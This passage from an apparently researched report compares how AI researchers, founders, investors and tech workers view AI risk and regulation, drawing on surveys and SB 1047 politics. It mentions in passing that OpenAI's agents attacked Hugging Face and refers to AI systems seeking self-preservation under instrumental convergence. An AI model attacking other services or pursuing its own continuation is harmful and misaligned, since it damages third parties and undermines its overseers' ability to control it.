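Someone who distrusts officials will probably choose a lower *r* and a higher *t*, so the values explanation is hard to separate from the risk-belief explanation here.

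### Libertarian reasons to limit AI

Libertarians usually hold that people may do as they like with their own lives and property as long as they don't harm others. A company training a model that might kill everyone endangers billions of people who never agreed to the risk. By that principle, stopping the company protects those people's rights, much as stopping someone from firing a gun into a crowd does.

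Libertarians usually prefer making people pay for harm after it happens to requiring permits beforehand, because liability leaves everyone free to act until they hurt somebody. But nobody could sue after human extinction, so when that is the possible harm, the same principle supports some restraint in advance.

It is hard to say how much risk justifies government limits. A rule against imposing any lethal risk on others would forbid driving. Scale matters, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But nobody can measure the chance for an AI model that precisely, and a government that could act on a guess could stop almost anything. Libertarians who favor limits would presumably want the state to show convincing evidence first, whereas a licensing system makes the company prove that its model is safe.

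Even Caplan makes an exception. He would accept a slight risk of totalitarianism as "the lesser evil" if nothing short of drastic measures could save humanity. But he warns that few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. His chapter is therefore an argument for demanding strong evidence, and someone who thinks the evidence about AI is now strong can use his exception. Bostrom likewise expects that people highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

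Some people with libertarian sympathies do support strong measures on AI. Buterin's d/acc program includes an emergency cut in computing power, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (formerly the Lincoln Network) praised the FRONTIER Act for leaving most of the industry alone. Both want any such power to be narrow. Bostrom's argument supports that approach more than his image of cameras around everyone's neck suggests. The argument calls only for suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and it doesn't justify a government that manages everything else.

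### How many founders would agree

No survey has asked founders whether a government able to stop AI would be more dangerous than AI. In 2017, only 23.5% of them accepted a state limited to defense and police, so few seem to share the libertarian philosophy behind much of this literature. Thiel's politics also aren't typical of founders, since he supported Trump in 2016 and most of them preferred Clinton.

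People can fear a world government without wanting a minimal state, and many founders already accept parts of the argument. Most opposed tight regulation of business, and on average they doubted that government runs social programs well, which would lead them to expect little from an AI regulator. Their apparent faith in progress would make delay seem like a large loss.

Other answers suggest the opposite. Founders were less hostile to regulating banks and drug companies than to regulating technology, perhaps because they thought those industries could do more harm. Nearly all the founders in Ferenstein's smaller 2015 survey believed that negotiation could settle disputes even between military enemies. Someone who believes this should expect that countries can agree to limit AI without a world government to compel them, which would greatly weaken Thierer's main objection.

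Founders also like free trade and immigration more than most Americans do, but this doesn't show whether they would welcome a global AI agency. Somin supports globalization but opposes world government, and he considers this consistent because open borders let people escape a bad government, while a world government would leave them nowhere to go. Founders who have hired engineers from many countries might find that more persuasive than Thiel's argument about the Antichrist.

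## How AI researchers' policy views differ from those of founders and investors

AI researchers have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in surveys since 2016, while no published survey of founders seems to include such estimates. Many researchers have no stake in an AI company, so their answers help to separate beliefs about risk from financial interests. But most surveys of researchers cover danger or the pace of progress, and very few cover laws.

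### What researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers who took part in 2016 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. One question was about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

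AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that survey, the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed Hungarian account of the results. The mean had risen by only about two points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

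Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it words the question in several ways to check whether the wording affects the answers. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one.

The 2024 survey went to 19,874 email addresses, and about one in ten people replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether worried people within each group responded more. Self-selection can matter a great deal. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event was about 50%.

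The AI Impacts survey also probably underrepresents frontier laboratories, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. It is therefore better evidence of what the wider research community thinks than of what employees of OpenAI or Anthropic think.

Most AI researchers worry more about other harms than about catastrophe, though someone can do so and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when free to write any answer.

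### What researchers want done

AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share that chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. If the same people also answered the question about the chance of catastrophe, at least 17% of researchers put it at 10% or more and did not prefer a slower pace. Perhaps they expected AI to save many lives, or thought that safety research would keep up. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, and 72% wanted more of it. Neither the question about pace nor the one about safety research was about laws.

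Researchers' opinions may have changed since 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had called for a slower pace. Nearly 40% said that companies should slow down work on the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) probably describes the same poll, and reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping. With only 103 respondents, either figure could be off by about ten points by chance alone. Cybernews also asked a different question from AI Impacts, so comparing their polls can't establish a trend. Of the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

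Few surveys ask researchers who should control AI's risks. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered American voters in October 2023. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organizations to manage most of the risks. About 15% of the experts and about 26% of the voters would have left the task to the companies. But the experts were less inclined than the voters to slow AI down, and they rated the risks as less likely and less damaging.

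That survey predates most of the current legislation, and its sample of experts is weak. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 people emailed took part, even though each was offered a $50 gift card. The answer about international bodies also combined treaties with nongovernmental organizations, even though the two have very different powers.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of AI experts and the public found a similar difference in optimism. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Although the experts were more optimistic, more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

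AI researchers were more divided about regulating AI systems that can feel or perceive. In a May 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 41% of them wanted governments to regulate immediately and 40% did not, while 66% of the public were in favor. The median researcher put the chance that any such system existed at 1%, so a researcher could sensibly reject these rules and still support safety tests for AI systems that do exist. Even on this subject, 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate.

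*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks in the study each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, so these estimates are not comparable with AI Impacts' figures for extinction.

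### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

Researchers disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the public. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

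| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while safety researchers were much more worried than either. But the percentages Field gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean only 14 from industry and 8 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers also came from an AI safety fellowship, which people join because they are already worried.

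Field found two clusters of belief among experts. One group thinks of AI as a tool that people can control, and the other expects it to become an agent that people can't control. The first group wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best humans. About 36% of the industry respondents, probably only five people, preferred rapid development.

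Many respondents held views from both clusters. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think that the danger deserves serious study but that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

### Scientists on both sides of SB 1047

Scientists took opposing positions on a specific bill, SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported it. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team.

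The researchers who opposed the bill used some of the same arguments as investors. Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, much as Andreessen Horowitz did. Li argued that the bill would discourage companies from sharing open models, which university researchers need because they can't afford to train their own. An academic with no shares in any company could object to the bill for that reason.

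The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Field cites Hinton and Bengio among those who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, and LeCun as thinking the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. Someone who shares LeCun's view would consider even a cheap test for catastrophic risk a waste of money.

Unlike the investors who endorsed the moratorium, Li did not object to every state law on frontier AI. Her position depended on the type of rule, and after the veto she helped lead the expert group that laid the basis for SB 53.

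### Employees who disagree with their employers

Employees of AI companies risk more than professors by supporting regulation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about dangers without retaliation. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, so signatories who still worked at those companies were contradicting their employer.

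Former employees risk less by signing than current ones do, and the leading companies have many thousands of workers, so the letter doesn't prove that most of those workers supported the bill. Like the letter that more than 130 founders signed against the bill, it shows only that some people in the group cared enough to sign.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, had over 1,100 signatories at launch. This time Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, which presumably made signing much safer than in 2024 and may help explain the larger number. The letter is poor evidence of a conflict between researchers and founders, since the leaders of two laboratories publicly agreed with it.

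Some researchers think that even these companies are reckless. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing toward AI they can't control. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he described the risk from existing models as low.

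In a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, laboratory leaders agree with their staff more than their public statements suggest. But he was describing private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

The nonprofit Palisade Research later published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. According to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. It had also released only 12 of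 its 22 interviews, so the other ten may be less alarming.

Irving disagrees with the laboratories' leaders about what to do. He thinks companies could simply stop, and that they exaggerate how much they need to coordinate with their rivals. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Researchers who share founders' fears can thus draw stricter conclusions, perhaps partly because they don't have to keep the company in business.

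### The poll of California's technology workers

Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*, a poll of 1,000 Californians on July 9, 2024, found that 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Among respondents who worked in technology, 64% were in favor and 17% against, compared with 58% and 20% among everyone else.

The difference is too small to mean much. The pollsters did not publish the number of technology workers, but judging from the overall averages, they made up roughly a tenth of the sample, or about 100 people. The margin of error was 5.2 points for the whole sample and would be about 16 for a group of 100, so technology workers could easily have been less supportive than other Californians.

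Technology workers' other answers confirm that the figures are unreliable. Only 46% wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, but 64% wanted the governor to sign it. They were much more likely than other people to support the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division (71% against 51%), but less likely to support making companies test whether large models could cause a catastrophe. 60% of technology workers were in favor of the tests and 23% against, compared with 68% and 9% of everyone else. It would be strange to want a new agency to enforce safety rules but not want the tests themselves.

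"Works in tech" is also a broad description. It could include an accountant at a software company or a founder, and few of these respondents would have been AI researchers.

The AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter AI rules, appears to have sponsored the poll, and the Future of Life Institute, which published it, has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The main question included the opponents' arguments about innovation, small developers and companies leaving the state. But it described the bill as making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions", a principle few people would reject. It left out Anthropic's main objection, that the state could sue before a catastrophe.

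Still, the poll does not suggest that technology workers as a group shared the hostility of the investors who lobbied against the bill. Even if true support was 16 points lower than the poll found, 48% would have been in favor, and opposition would probably still have been smaller than support.

### Why the groups are hard to compare

No known survey has asked researchers, founders and investors the same question. The table lists the most comparable evidence for each group, including figures from the surveys of founders, investors and chief executives discussed earlier.

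| Group | Closest evidence | Problem with comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 51% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more (2024) | The question was about danger, not about laws |
| Founders | 79% opposed tight regulation of business (2017) | The question did not mention AI |
| Venture capitalists | 84% were concerned that AI could disempower its users (2025–2026) | The investors were volunteers, and the harm was to individual users |
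| Chief executives | 42% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years (2023) | The question asked whether it could happen, not how likely it was |
| California technology workers | 64% supported SB 1047 (2024) | About 100 people in unknown jobs |

AI Impacts and the investors' survey used "disempowerment" to mean different things, so a reader who compares their results might wrongly conclude that investors fear AI more than researchers do.

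The groups' conduct is easier to compare, but the examples come mostly from activists. Y Combinator's founders and the employees who wrote to Newsom took opposite sides on SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Hinton. This is good evidence of a gap between the outspoken members of each group, but the gap may be much smaller among the rest. A third of the researchers in the 2024 survey wanted faster progress, and they might object to little in an investor's letter. Founders were less hostile to regulating industries that they may have thought could do serious harm.

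Laboratory leaders look more extreme than researchers in one comparison, their forecasts of AI progress. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular forecasting survey, in which the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did. A founder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has more reason both to invest in it and to fear its near-term effects.

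### Knowledge, shares and careers

Researchers may worry more than investors because they understand the systems better. Field's results give this idea limited support. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the theory that AI systems with many different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some experts may also have learned the term because they were already worried.

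Field tested the effect of information by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the changes were not statistically significant. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but if they are enough to explain the supposed danger, ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason experts disagree. Technical knowledge doesn't settle the question either, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the rest.

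Knowledge of unreleased models could matter more. Employees of AI labs see models before anyone else, and Coxon and Hubinger may have been reacting to things a professor can't see. The AI Impacts survey is a poor test of this because few of its respondents are likely to work at those labs.

Financial interests explain investors' positions better than they explain researchers'. Many of the laboratory employees who asked for SB 1047 presumably owned shares that strict rules could have made less valuable. In Field's survey, academics who own nothing in AI were far less worried than safety researchers, many of whom work or hope to work for AI companies or for organizations that study the risk. If money were decisive, those academics should be the most willing to regulate AI. Safety researchers also have an interest in other people taking the danger seriously, because that concern funds their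 jobs. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses each job. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who think the fear is silly are more likely to start or fund an AI company. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Researchers who stop believing this about their own work may leave, as Coxon did, and the staff who remain are then on average more comfortable with the company's plans. Anthropic attracts recruits who are already worried, which can have the opposite effect.

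A researcher's specialty seems to matter much more to their views than whether they work for a university or a company. Academic and industry respondents differed by only 0.3 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a group of about 14.

### Researchers who also found companies

People who are both researchers and founders offer a way to test these explanations. If owning a company determined their policy views, they would side with other founders regardless of their beliefs about AI.

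Researchers who start companies don't all side with other founders. Dario Amodei, a researcher before he co-founded Anthropic, told Governor Gavin Newsom that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although the bill would have covered his company. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Li had just co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. At the time, neither business was likely to train a model costing more than $100 million, the bill's threshold, but both could have suffered if large companies had stopped publishing open models. Li and Ng's opposition is therefore consistent with their interests, while Amodei's position is harder to explain that way.

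Bengio and Hinton had also founded companies. ServiceNow had bought Bengio's start-up, Element AI, and Google had bought Hinton's years before either man campaigned for AI regulation. The 2017 survey of founders includes too few former owners like them. They no longer had a start-up to protect, so their support for SB 1047 doesn't show whether they would have backed it as owners.

LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction from AI and opposed SB 1047 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, before he left to start his own company. Founding the company can't have caused these views, but Meta, which also opposed the bill, was paying him at the time.

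Among these six people, beliefs about AI's dangers predict positions on SB 1047 better than ownership does. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all took the risk of catastrophe seriously and favored the bill to varying degrees, while LeCun, the clearest skeptic, opposed it. But six famous scientists are not a representative sample, and some of them may have found it easier to believe what suited their work. AI Impacts could provide better evidence by asking its survey respondents whether they have founded a company or hold shares in one, and what they think of a specific law.
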